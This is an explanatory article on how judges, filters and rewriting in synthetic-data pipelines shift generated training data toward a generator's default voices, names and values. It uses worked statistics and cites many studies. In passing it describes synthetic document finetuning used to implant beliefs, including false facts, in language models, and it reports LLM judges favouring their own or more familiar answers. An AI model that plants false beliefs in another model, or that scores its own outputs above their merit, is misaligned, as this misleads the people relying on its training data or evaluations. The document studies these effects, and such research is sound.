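# How model-based filtering and rewriting pull synthetic training data back toward the generator's defaults

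## The synthetic-data pipeline and what a generator's default is

Synthetic training data is text that a language model writes and developers use to train another model, or a newer version of the same one. It supplies material that is scarce on the web, such as worked solutions to hard mathematics problems or stories about an AI system that behaves in a particular way. In most methods, according to *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a model produces many samples and a filter then discards the ones that look poor. Some pipelines also plan, critique and rewrite the documents, usually with language models. Language models have their own habits in names, phrasing, subject matter and moral tone, so a designer who asks for unusual voices or values at the start may find fewer of them, or weaker ones, in the finished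 dataset.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, once counted 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" across its synthetic data. It was using synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on generated documents that are written in the style of pretraining text and treat some fact, value or character as real. The count is hard to turn into a rate, because one document can repeat a name many times and the total number of documents is unstated (a typical Apollo training run used about 9,600). It is still far more than any realistic sample of text would contain. The researchers responded by adding a list of names, phrases and patterns to avoid to the generation prompt, and by including randomly generated names in the prompt to add variety.

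### One document's way through the pipeline

A pipeline starts from a target, which is the distribution of texts or the written set of values that the designers want the data to represent. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) wrote their target as a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the fact they wanted to implant is true. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which describes work on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, uses a short "traits document" instead.

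The pipeline starts with planning. The generator, the model that drafts the data, takes the target behaviour and lists document types, such as news articles or textbook passages, and then specific ideas for each type. If the designers want a model that tells people unwelcome truths, one idea might be a letter to a harbour newsletter in which a retired ferry mechanic, writing in dialect, complains that an AI system would not agree that his engine was sound. This plan limits every later stage, because filtering cannot add a kind of document that was never drafted. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) makes the same point about data for preference training, where only behaviour that the sampled responses contain can reach the training signal.

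The generator then writes the full letter from the idea and the description of the target. Wang and colleagues sampled several documents from each idea.

Next, a model receives the draft with instructions to find anything unrealistic or inconsistent, and it writes a new version that replaces the draft. Wang and colleagues added this step to their pipeline and at first reported that it substantially strengthened the implanted belief. Two months later they disclosed a bug. The drafting model had never received the universe context, so its drafts sometimes contradicted the fact, and the rewriting step had been correcting those contradictions. Rewriting still seems to help, but with the bug fixed, the benefit was "more modest". An instruction to make the letter more realistic could also remove the mechanic's dialect at this stage.

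A judge, which is a language model that evaluates texts, now uses a set of criteria to score the letter or to accept or reject it. The filter then uses these results to choose which texts to keep, without changing their wording. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), the criteria are coherence and how closely the document sticks to its topic, and the filter keeps about 200 to 500 documents per fact. A letter that is half about ferry engines may score badly on the second criterion, even if it is otherwise good.

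Deduplication then removes any remaining texts that are identical or too similar. To compare meaning rather than exact wording, developers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings serves as a similarity score. The mechanic's letter has few near neighbours, so it should be kept.

The remaining documents are used for training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web documents and trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the mixture as if it were pretraining text. In some experiments, Anthropic has followed such documents with chat transcripts. When Slocum and colleagues compared their method with training on paraphrases of a single description, they found variety among the documents was a key reason the implanted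 facts carried over to new contexts. Filtering out unusual documents can therefore weaken the model's ability to apply those facts in new contexts, as well as affect its style. Real pipelines often leave out some of these stages or run them in a different order.

### What a model writes when nobody asks for anything in particular

A generator's default is what it writes when the prompt asks for nothing unusual in style, content or values. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) came close to observing it directly. They gave 16 open models from four families openings with no topic, such as the single word "Actually," and collected 256,000 continuations. Generators do not all share a single default, at least in subject matter. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of cases and mathematics in 24.6%. Meta's Llama models wrote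 literary text most often (9.1%), DeepSeek's wrote religious text more than any other family did, and Alibaba's Qwen wrote multiple-choice exam questions.

A model's default depends on how it is prompted. Kwon and Zou left out the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking in a conversation. When they put it back, models often replied with a short question about what the user wanted. A default also does not measure ability. GPT-OSS wrote about law in under 0.2% of its samples, but it does not necessarily do worse than the other models on law benchmarks.

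The average of the training data explains at most part of a generator's default. There is some support for its role in *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025), where two families of small models produced text closer to their pretraining corpus when they had no context than when they were continuing a real document. But current models, given little direction, keep writing stories about a lighthouse keeper named Elias. Hamilton and Mimno, in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), looked for the source in the training data of OLMo 3, a model whose data is public. Only about 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data, just under 4%, contained any of the 11 telltale words. Those stories were less than one in a million of all the documents the model saw, so counting what is common in the training data would not have predicted this default.

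Perplexity gives a way to put a number on how typical a text is for a given model. It measures how surprising the text is. For a text of n tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) ).

A model that gave every token in a text a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20 on it. Low perplexity means the text is predictable to the model, and a generator's default output tends to have low perplexity for that generator. Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so the mechanic's letter might have a much higher perplexity for one model than for another.

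### Why instruct models have strong defaults

Most generators are instruct models, which are base models (trained only to predict text) that have been trained further to follow instructions. During that further training, models tend to undergo mode collapse, meaning that they concentrate on a few typical outputs when many would be acceptable. Researchers use the term loosely for many kinds of lost diversity (Rios-Sialer, 2026, *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*). In an example from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), three requests for a story opening with the words "Without a goodbye" produced three stories in which a woman named Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold.

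Zhang and colleagues trace part of this to the people who rate model outputs. In a common form of post-training, people compare answers, developers fit a reward function to those comparisons, and the model then learns to produce answers with high reward. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do the same with text, the reward r for an answer y is its real usefulness u plus a bonus for being typical, where p(y) is the probability that the base model gives to the answer:

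r(y) = u(y) + α · log p(y).

The weight α says how strong the bonus is. Post-training also penalises the model, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. It is a standard result that the best policy under such a penalty multiplies the base model's probability by exp(r/β). Putting in the reward above gives

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(u(y)/β).

With any positive α, the exponent on p is greater than 1, which sharpens the distribution. Suppose the base model would produce three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3, and the tuned model produces them about 78%, 17% and 5% of the time. The first joke gains only because it was already the most typical. Equally good options are common in fiction, dialogue and most of the documents that a synthetic-data pipeline produces.

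One test of whether raters have this bias used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset of human ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. The answer with the higher probability under a base model still tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. This is decent evidence that the bias exists, and similar checks were run on other preference datasets. The size of α is less certain. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and if clear prose is also more predictable, part of the estimated α reflects real quality.

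Human taste also cannot explain the whole collapse in diversity. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems written by one model, Tulu 3 70B, at successive stages of its training. Their measure was one minus the average cosine similarity between the poems' embeddings. The base model scored 45.4%. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the score under ordinary prompting was 20.8%, and after preference training it was 10.8%. About seven tenths of this model's loss therefore came during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began.

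In the same work, the researchers had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics problems each and fine-tuned three smaller models on this synthetic data. Training on problems from ordinary one-at-a-time prompts lowered average accuracy on three benchmarks from 32.8% to 30.6%. Training on problems from a version of verbalized sampling, a technique in which the prompt asks for several outputs along with their probabilities, raised it from 32.8% to 37.5%.

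### Three effects that look alike

Complaints about synthetic data often conflate three problems: the data can become less varied, their average can move toward the generator's default, and the values the designers asked for can weaken. These problems often occur together, but each can occur alone, and a method that measures or fixes one may not work for the others.

Suppose a dataset has ten equally common narrators, all unlike the generator's usual ones, and every document in it shows an AI system telling someone an unwelcome truth. Two documents picked at random have the same narrator with probability 1/10.

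- A filter keeps only the five strangest narrators. The chance of a match doubles to 1/5, so variety has fallen. The data have moved away from the default, if anything, and the value is intact.
- A rewriting step swaps each narrator for a different one of the generator's ten stock characters. The chance of a match is still 1/10 and the AI system is as frank as before, but the voices are now the generator's own.
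- A rewriting step leaves all ten narrators alone and adds a clause to each document saying that the AI system speaks frankly "unless it would upset the customer". Variety is the same and the average embedding has hardly moved. The value that the designers wanted has gone.

Real data show the same separation between variety and the default. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages and tried several ways to stop them reusing names. They measured the probability that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories have the same name, and split it into a part from names that were already common in the model's ordinary output and a part from all other names. A fixed list of banned names lowered the first part but raised the second, as the models used their default names less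 and repeated other names instead. The share of names that appear in civil registries also fell by more than half. A method that kept a running count of the names in use and steered away from frequent ones cut the average probability of a match from 7.3% to 0.4%.

The list of things to avoid in Apollo's fix moves documents off "Sarah Chen", but on this evidence it may only replace that name with the model's next default. Putting random names into the prompt deals with the repetition itself, because the model no longer chooses the name. Apollo's researchers described the random names as a success but gave no before-and-after count, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues did not test that approach, so we can only guess how much each change contributed.

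Defaults can also override requested content. Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse. Given only that request, the model wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. When the story already began with a nurse "and his partner", the model sometimes changed the plot to make the nurse a woman. An embedding-based diversity score over a large set of love stories could easily miss this, even though the model failed to follow the opening it was given.

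### How far the collapse goes

Two findings from the second half of 2026 complicate the picture of models that can only repeat themselves.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with the human populations they should imitate. Their measure uses C(p), the probability that two independent responses to the same prompt, drawn from a distribution p, are identical. This is the sum of the squared probabilities of the responses. For long outputs, they used average similarity instead of exact matches. The collision ratio is R = C(model)/C(target). A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as the target, and a ratio below 1 means that the model is more varied than the target, which they call over-dispersion. On three large social surveys, three of the four instruct models they tested had median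 ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, which indicates mode collapse. On programming problems, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model's output was more varied than human programmers' solutions.

Fine-tuning on samples from the target moved the ratios toward 1 from both directions. Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the gap between the two collision probabilities cannot exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from target to model, a standard measure of how badly the model predicts the target's text. A model that predicts the target well enough must therefore get its variety roughly right. Their result undercuts the idea that lack of variety is built into language models. It is less useful for synthetic-data pipelines, which people typically run because they have few samples of the target to train on. The four models were also small, with at most about four billion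 parameters. The ratio measures only variety, so a model can score 1 while putting its probability on quite different answers from the target's.

For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open-weight models write more than 1.1 million poems in 15 forms and on 248 topics. Every model used the word "light" in over 40% of its poems, and the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of each model's rhymes. Yet each model also produced between 9,817 and 20,077 distinct rhyming pairs within two lines of each other. The researchers call this laziness rather than inability.

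The distinction seems to describe the data correctly, though some of the recovered variety is less impressive than it looks from the totals.

Part of it came from the 70,680 different prompts, and part consists of errors such as "unrelentless". For comparison, the top 1% of pairs covered only 12% of rhymes in a collection of published human poems. But that collection has 1,442 poems, and the share of the top 1% tends to rise as a collection grows.

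*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports similar results from a simpler test, which used questions with many right answers. A single response from Llama 8B or GPT-4o covered about 6% of the valid answers. Asking for ten covered 48%, and asking for up to a thousand covered 94% to 97%. A plain request for a long list did about as well as verbalized sampling. A pipeline can usually get unusual drafts by asking for enough drafts, but the unusual ones are rare, so a filter with even a mild preference for typical text could remove most of them.

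## How a filter changes a distribution

A filter changes what a dataset contains by letting some kinds of draft through more often than others. Suppose the generator writes text x with probability p(x) and the filter accepts it with probability a(x). The accepted texts then follow the distribution

q(x) = p(x) · a(x) / E[a],

where E[a] is the average acceptance probability over all drafts, or simply the share of drafts that pass. What matters for a text is its acceptance probability relative to that average. A strict judge that is equally strict with every kind of text makes the dataset smaller and otherwise leaves it as it was.

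*Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment* (Rao, 1984) traces the idea behind this formula to 1934 work by the statistician Ronald Fisher and applies it to skulls from ancient graves in Africa. Researchers could measure cranial capacity only on unbroken skulls. In at least two series of measurements, the average capacity of the unbroken skulls was smaller than the estimated average for the broken ones. Small skulls had apparently survived burial intact more often, so the measured average was too low for the population, even though nobody had set out to select small skulls. In the same way, a judge that checks only whether a letter keeps to its topic will reject letters in dialect more often if they wander off topic more often.

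### Which way the average moves

Let f(x) be any number that describes a text, such as its length, or 1 if it contains dialect and 0 if it does not. The average of f over the accepted texts is E[f·a]/E[a]. Subtracting the average over all drafts gives

change in the mean of f = (E[f·a] − E[f]·E[a]) / E[a] = Cov(f, a) / E[a].

The covariance is positive if texts with a high f tend to pass more often, and negative if they tend to pass less often. When f measures distance from the generator's default, a negative covariance means the filter moves the data toward that default. The same covariance has a larger effect when fewer drafts pass.

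Biologists know a more general version as the Price equation. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, derived it for gene frequencies, but Price also gave an example that is a filter in the present sense. If some students are more likely than others to pass a course, the equation gives the difference in mean IQ between those who enter and those who finish, as long as the course itself leaves IQs unchanged. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes the full version, which also covers items that change on the way, as

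change in the mean of f = Cov(w, f) + E[w · Δf].

Here w is a(x)/E[a], and Δf is the change in each item's own value. The first term describes a filter and the second a rewriting step. As Frank emphasises, the equation only divides a change into parts. It holds for every filter and does not explain why a judge accepts one text and rejects another.

If f is the judge's acceptance probability a, the covariance becomes a variance, which cannot be negative, and filtering raises the average acceptance probability by Var(a)/E[a]. The judge's average score for the filtered data is therefore never lower than for the drafts, so a higher average from that judge is not evidence that the data improved.

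### A variant that starts at 30%

Suppose 300 of 1,000 draft letters are in dialect and the other 700 are in the generator's default voice. The judge passes 60% of the dialect letters and 90% of the default ones, which leaves 180 and 630. Dialect's share falls from 30% to 22.2%. The covariance identity gives the same drop of 7.8 percentage points, since (0.18 − 0.30 × 0.81)/0.81 ≈ −0.078.

Each pass multiplies the odds of dialect against default by 60/90, or two thirds, so the odds are easier to follow than the shares. A second filter with the same pass rates leaves 108 dialect letters and 567 default ones, which brings dialect down to 16.0%. Neither filter looks harsh from its overall pass rate, since each passes more than 80% of what it receives.

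This assumes that the second filter's verdicts are independent of the first's. If a judge always gives the same text the same verdict, running it again removes nothing and the share stays at 22.2%. Two different judges with similar preferences would probably produce a share between these two results.

If a rewriting step then turns 20% of the dialect letters into default ones and 2% of the default letters into dialect, about 86 of the 108 dialect letters stay in dialect and about 11 new ones appear. Dialect letters now make up 14.5% of the 675 documents, roughly half their original share. Only 29% of the original 300 dialect letters remain in the set in dialect, while 79% of the original default letters remain in the default voice. Swapping the two filters would change nothing, but rewriting before filtering would lower the dialect share to 13.1%.

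*Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (Bashir, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) reports counts from a real pipeline that allow the same calculation. A language model wrote question-answer pairs about German statutes at four levels of difficulty. A reviewer model then discarded pairs that were vague, redundant or unsupported by the statutes.

| Type of question | Drafts | Kept | Pass rate | Share before | Share after |
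|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: what a clause states | 12,048 | 9,993 | 82.9% | 37.9% | 41.8% |
| Level 2: a client's question in everyday words | 12,194 | 8,986 | 73.7% | 38.4% | 37.6% |
| Level 3: an invented scenario | 7,094 | 4,485 | 63.2% | 22.3% | 18.8% |
| Level 4: a scenario involving several provisions | 441 | 441 | 100% | 1.4% | 1.8% |

When the researchers asked GPT-4 for questions without specifying levels, it typically wrote short recall questions, such as which provision governs a matter. Level 1 is the closest to that default, and its share rose while the share of invented scenarios fell. The reviewer was more than twice as likely to reject a Level 3 question as a Level 1 question. Bashir and colleagues describe the rejections as concentrated in Levels 1 and 2, but that is true only of the raw counts.

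Level 4 moved the other way. The generator had instructions to write nothing at that level if the provisions did not support a valid scenario, so weak drafts may never have reached the reviewer. The review prompt was also written for pairs based on a single clause, so the 100% pass rate could mean that the check was light. At every level, the reviewer had to reject any answer containing information that was not in the clause. Answers that apply a law to invented facts probably break that rule more often, so the counts don't establish a bias against scenarios as such.

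### Features that vary by degree

Let x measure how far a letter's voice is from the generator's default, with the default at 0. The prompts asked for unusual voices, so suppose that the drafts follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. The judge has its own idea of a typical letter, which is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and it weights each draft by the square root of that density. The square root makes this a fairly mild judge. Leaving out constants, the survivors follow

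q(x) ∝ exp(−(x − 2)²/2) · exp(−x²/4).

Multiplying out gives an exponent of −(3/4)x² + 2x plus a constant, so the survivors also follow a normal distribution, with variance 1/(2 × 3/4) = 0.67 and mean 2 × 0.67 = 1.33. The mean has moved a third of the way to the default, and the variance has fallen by a third. The share of letters with the most unusual voices, those with x above 3, falls much more, from 15.9% of the drafts to 2.1% of the survivors.

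The shift and the narrowing can also occur separately. If the judge weighted drafts by exp(−2x/3), the survivors would have the same mean of 1.33, but their variance would still be 1. If the judge's acceptance probability instead peaked at 2, the mean of the drafts, the mean would stay at 2 while the variance fell to 0.67. The covariance between x and acceptance would then be zero, so tracking only the mean would miss the loss of variance. Applying the identity to the squared distance from the mean would reveal it.

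Narrowing is not always harmful. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a linear regression in which a judge accepts synthetic data points that lie close enough to its own predictions. One round of retraining on the accepted points can reduce the variance of the regression estimate, but it may also bias it toward the judge's own estimate, and over many rounds the two converge. Whether the total error falls depends on how biased and how strict the judge is, and on how much synthetic data there is. Accepting bias to reduce variance is much less attractive for a collection of narrators, because the designers asked for the spread, whereas spread around a regression's one right answer is noise.

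### Choosing the best of n drafts

Many pipelines use best-of-n sampling, which draws n drafts for each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Let u be the fraction of possible drafts that a given draft would beat, and assume there are no ties. The winner ranks below u only if all n drafts do, which has probability uⁿ. A draft at rank u therefore gets a weight of n·uⁿ⁻¹. For n = 4 the weight is 4u³, so the best draft becomes four times as common and the median draft half as common. The top quarter of drafts supplies 68% of the winners, and the bottom quarter supplies 0.4%.

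The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the winners from the drafts is the average of the logarithm of this weight over the winners. Among winners, log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is

log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With four drafts and natural logarithms, that is 1.386 − 0.75 = 0.636.

For language models, this formula is only an upper bound, though researchers commonly treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. They give the counterexample of a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which always scores higher. The best of four draws is the worse output one time in sixteen, and the divergence is 0.459. The divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.693, for any number of drafts, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is too high because the model can produce the same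 output more than once. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, or 24δ for four drafts, which is negligible for page-long documents. *Information Theoretic Guarantees* extends the result to continuous outputs.

The bound is the same whatever the judge prefers, and a minority style can nearly disappear without the filter reaching it. In the dialect example, suppose the judge always prefers a default letter. A dialect letter then wins only if all four drafts are in dialect, so dialect falls from 30% of the drafts to 0.8% of the selected letters. The divergence in the dialect share is only about 0.32, half of what the bound allows. A judge that always prefers dialect would raise the share to 76% with the same four drafts.

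Beirami and colleagues also analysed a hard threshold, where the generator keeps drafting until a text scores high enough. The divergence is then log(1/pass rate). A threshold that one draft in four meets also takes four drafts on average, but its divergence is 1.386, more than twice the figure for the best of four. Best-of-n moves the data less because it keeps one draft from every group, including the 32% of groups of four in which no draft meets the threshold.

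Selection can also be softer than taking the top score. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied users who pick one of K images, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of each image's score. This multiplies an image's probability by a weight between 0 and K, so a choice among four can make an image at most four times as common, but almost arbitrarily rare. As K grows, the weight approaches exp(score)/E[exp(score)], which has the same form as the effect of preference training on a model. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a bound on the divergence from this limit that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of drafts. For scores between 0 and 1 at a temperature of 1, the divergence is at most 0.066 with four drafts.

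The mix of ideas in the filtered data also depends on how many accepted drafts the pipeline keeps for each prompt. Suppose that 30% of the planned ideas call for dialect, each idea gets eight independent drafts, and the pass rates are 60% and 90% as before. Keeping every accepted draft lowers the dialect share to 22.2%. Keeping only the first accepted draft for each idea leaves it at almost exactly 30%, because all eight drafts of a dialect idea fail only 0.07% of the time. The filter can still favour the tamest draft of each idea, but it barely changes the mix of ideas. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on its own solutions to mathematics questions, with eight attempts at each. Training on every accepted solution gave worse results than training on only the first accepted one. The paper's possible explanations include overweighting of questions with many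 accepted solutions, redundancy, and weak solutions that passed the filter, but the experiment does not separate them.

### What a filter cannot add

If p(x) is zero, q(x) is zero too, however the judge scores x. Since a(x) cannot exceed 1, filtering also cannot increase any text's share by more than a factor of 1/E[a], so a filter that passes half of the drafts can at most double any text's share. To raise a voice from one draft in 1,000 to half of the dataset, even a perfect judge would have to reject 998 of every 1,000 drafts.

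Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, measured the limit on what selection can achieve in a task with known answers. They trained a small transformer to predict the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices and had it produce 50 candidate answers for each matrix. For 60.4% of the matrices, at least one candidate was within 1% of the truth. For the other 39.6%, no filter could have selected a correct answer. Choosing the candidate with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one to which the model assigned the highest probability, gave an accuracy of 19.2%, slightly below the 20.2% that the model reached with a single answer.

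Bashir and colleagues call their reviewer "strictly subtractive" for the same reason, and rely on the prompts for variety. Their models improved on legal questions after training on the filtered data. But the unfiltered data they compared it with also came from a simpler prompt, so we can't credit the gain to the filter alone.

### When filtering helps

Filtering moves data toward the target when most drafts are close to the default and the judge passes on-target drafts at a higher rate than the others. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drafts have the voice that the designers asked for, and the judge passes 90% of those and 30% of the rest. That leaves 90 drafts with the voice and 270 without it, so the share with the voice rises from 10% to 25%. A second, independent filter with the same pass rates leaves 81 of each, which raises the share to 50%. Together, the two filters discard 838 of the 1,000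 drafts.

Feng and colleagues worked out how good a judge has to be in an idealised case, with yes-or-no labels and unlimited synthetic data. Let φ be the pass rate of correctly labelled items and ψ the pass rate of wrongly labelled ones. A model trained on the filtered data becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below

1 / (1 + ψ/φ),

and perfectly wrong if it is above. This threshold is the error rate at which half of the filtered labels are wrong. Without a filter it is 50%. A judge that passes 90% of the correct items and 60% of the wrong ones raises it to 60%, so even a rather poor judge can help. The sudden switch from perfect to useless is a product of the idealisation, but the ranking of judges by this threshold agreed well with results in their experiments. On the eigenvalue task, training on 10 million unfiltered answers gave a model worse than the generator,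 while filtering with a perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy.

A more capable model is not necessarily a better filter. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues had a fine-tuned Llama 2 model summarise news articles and kept the summaries with the lowest perplexity. The model trained on the selected summaries beat the generator when Llama 2 itself computed the perplexities. When Llama 3 computed them, the result was about the same as choosing at random, although Llama 3 wrote better summaries. Selecting predictable text with Llama 2 therefore improved the data as measured by word overlap with a professionally written summary, but this measure would not detect a loss of variety.

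Even a verifier that makes no mistakes can leave mostly examples of what the model already does well. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a linear regression in which the verifier has the true answers and accepts any synthetic answer within a set distance of the correct one. When errors come more from the model itself than from random noise added during generation, the accepted questions tend to be those the model already answered well, and retraining on them improves it less. In a different setting, where retraining updates only some of the parameters, making the verifier stricter first lowered the error and then raised it, partly because fewer samples were left. A moderate amount of added noise could also reduce the error.

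A filter can reduce the share of dialect in a dataset even when its judge is unbiased. Suppose a generator writes letters by ferry mechanics, some of them in dialect. If it writes dialect badly, an accurate judge of quality will reject more of the dialect letters, and the covariance between dialect and acceptance will be negative. A judge that prefers familiar text would produce the same pass rates. Telling the two apart requires comparing how judges score familiar and unfamiliar texts of equal quality.

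## Why judge models favour familiar text

A judge has expectations about how text usually goes, and its scores may partly reflect how well a draft meets them. A simple model of the score that judge J gives to a text x is

s(x) = u(x) + γ · log p_J(x) + δ · own(x) + error.

Here u(x) is the text's quality, log p_J(x) is its average log-probability per token under the judge, and own(x) is 1 if the judge wrote the text and 0 otherwise. A positive γ is familiarity bias, meaning the judge scores predictable text higher than its quality warrants. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than other judges do or than ground truth supports. A positive δ produces self-preference directly, but a positive γ also produces it indirectly because a model's own writing tends to be predictable to that model.

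For a filter, γ usually matters more than δ. When one model writes and judges all the drafts, δ, the flat bonus for authorship, adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't change which of the n drafts scores highest. But γ still gives higher scores to the drafts closest to what the judge would have written by default. δ can change which drafts are selected only when the pool also includes drafts by other models or by people.

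### Early evidence from GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, compared GPT-4 with expert raters on SummEval, a dataset of 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries of each. They grouped the summaries by rating, once using GPT-4's ratings and once using the experts', and computed the average perplexity of each group. They did the same for the articles behind the summaries. The results for coherence were:

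| Coherence rating | Summaries, rated by GPT-4 | Summaries, rated by experts | Articles, by GPT-4's rating of the summary | Articles, by experts' rating of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

Summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 had an average perplexity 2.81 lower than those it rated 2. For the experts' ratings, the difference was only 0.44. Perhaps more tellingly, GPT-4 gave higher coherence ratings to summaries of predictable articles, although a predictable article doesn't make its summary any better. The experts' ratings show no such trend.

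The table is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size. The perplexities came from a GPT-3 model, not from GPT-4 itself. Group averages also depend on how each rater uses the scale, so a judge that rarely gives its top rating would show a steeper slope even if its bias were the same.

Asking a judge model to score several criteria at once may not reduce the bias. When GPT-4 rated all four SummEval qualities in a single output, its scores for coherence and factual consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human ratings. A letter written in dialect that loses points for coherence would probably also lose points on every criterion the judge scores afterward.

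Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, first released in 2024, tried to trace self-preference back to perplexity. They used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared the answers of two models, and had eight of the models act as judges. Their measure of bias is

P(judge picks its own answer | people picked it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people picked that one).

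GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer, but in only 118 of the 278 where they preferred the other model's. That gives it a bias of 0.520, the largest of the eight models. Three of the weaker models had a negative bias.

The 0.520 figure probably overstates the judge's bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, and when one side wins that often, the pairs it loses tend to be close. Even an unbiased judge would get more of the close pairs wrong.

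The perplexity test covered six open models. Most of them picked the more predictable answer more often, and four did so more strongly than people did. Wataoka and colleagues then compared pairs with the same difference in perplexity. In four of the six models, the judge chose its own answers about as often as equally predictable answers by other models. In the formula, γ was positive and δ was close to zero. The test left out GPT-4, which had the largest bias, because its probabilities were not available. Wataoka and colleagues added several Llama models, whose verdicts also followed perplexity more closely than people's did. The dataset contained no answers by those models, so the test could not compare how they judged their own texts and those of others.

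### Deserved preference and ordinary error

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where each answer is right or wrong. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. In pairs where exactly one answer was right, when the largest Qwen2.5 model preferred its own mathematics answer, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. On factual questions and programming, the figure for the largest models was between 81% and 89%. Models that did better at a task also judged it more accurately, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.90.

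Most of the harm occurs on questions the judge gets wrong. On these questions, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer over a right one in 86% of the mathematics comparisons and 73% of the factual ones. Stronger models made fewer errors, but when they were wrong, they tended to choose their own answer more often than weaker models did.

Much of this reassurance does not apply to voices and values, which can't be checked against an answer key. A model that solves equations well is a better judge of equations, but that gives little reason to trust its judgment of whether a passage reads as if a retired ferry mechanic wrote it.

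Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, questioned the harmful part as well. A judge that could not solve a problem may be unable to tell which of two answers is right, whoever wrote them. Their control works as follows:

1. Take a question that the judge answered wrongly and a reference model answered correctly.
2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer over the right one.
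3. Replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and record the probability again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

For Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics, the average probability in step 2 was 54.1%, of which 20.0 percentage points remained after the subtraction. Across judges and datasets, the control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving 10.4%. The researchers attribute the removed portion to the judges' uncertainty. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant after the control. The paper's abstract describes the 89.6% differently, but its body and conclusion both support this reading.

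The average includes reductions of more than 100%, for judges that favoured their own wrong answers less than other models' wrong answers, and these offset the cases where a bias remained. Llama 3.3 70B still had a surplus of 23.3 points on factual questions, and Gemma 2 9B still had 22.9 points on open-ended instructions. The average reduction was 99% for mathematics, 79% for open-ended instructions and 68% for questions about truthfulness. Synthetic documents are more like open-ended instructions than mathematics, so the 10.4% figure may be too low for them.

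The result is also weaker evidence about familiarity than about authorship. Both answers in the subtraction are wrong, so quality roughly cancels, leaving δ plus γ times the difference in log-probability between the two answers. If the judge finds the other model's answer almost as predictable as its own, familiarity bias cancels too, however strong it is, so a judge could show no bias on this test and still reject most text written in dialect.

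A judge that guesses at random accepts all kinds of text at the same rate, so uncertainty alone does not move data toward a default. But Roytburg and colleagues note that an uncertain judge may rely on shallow cues. If fluency is one of those cues, the judge's errors would favour default text.

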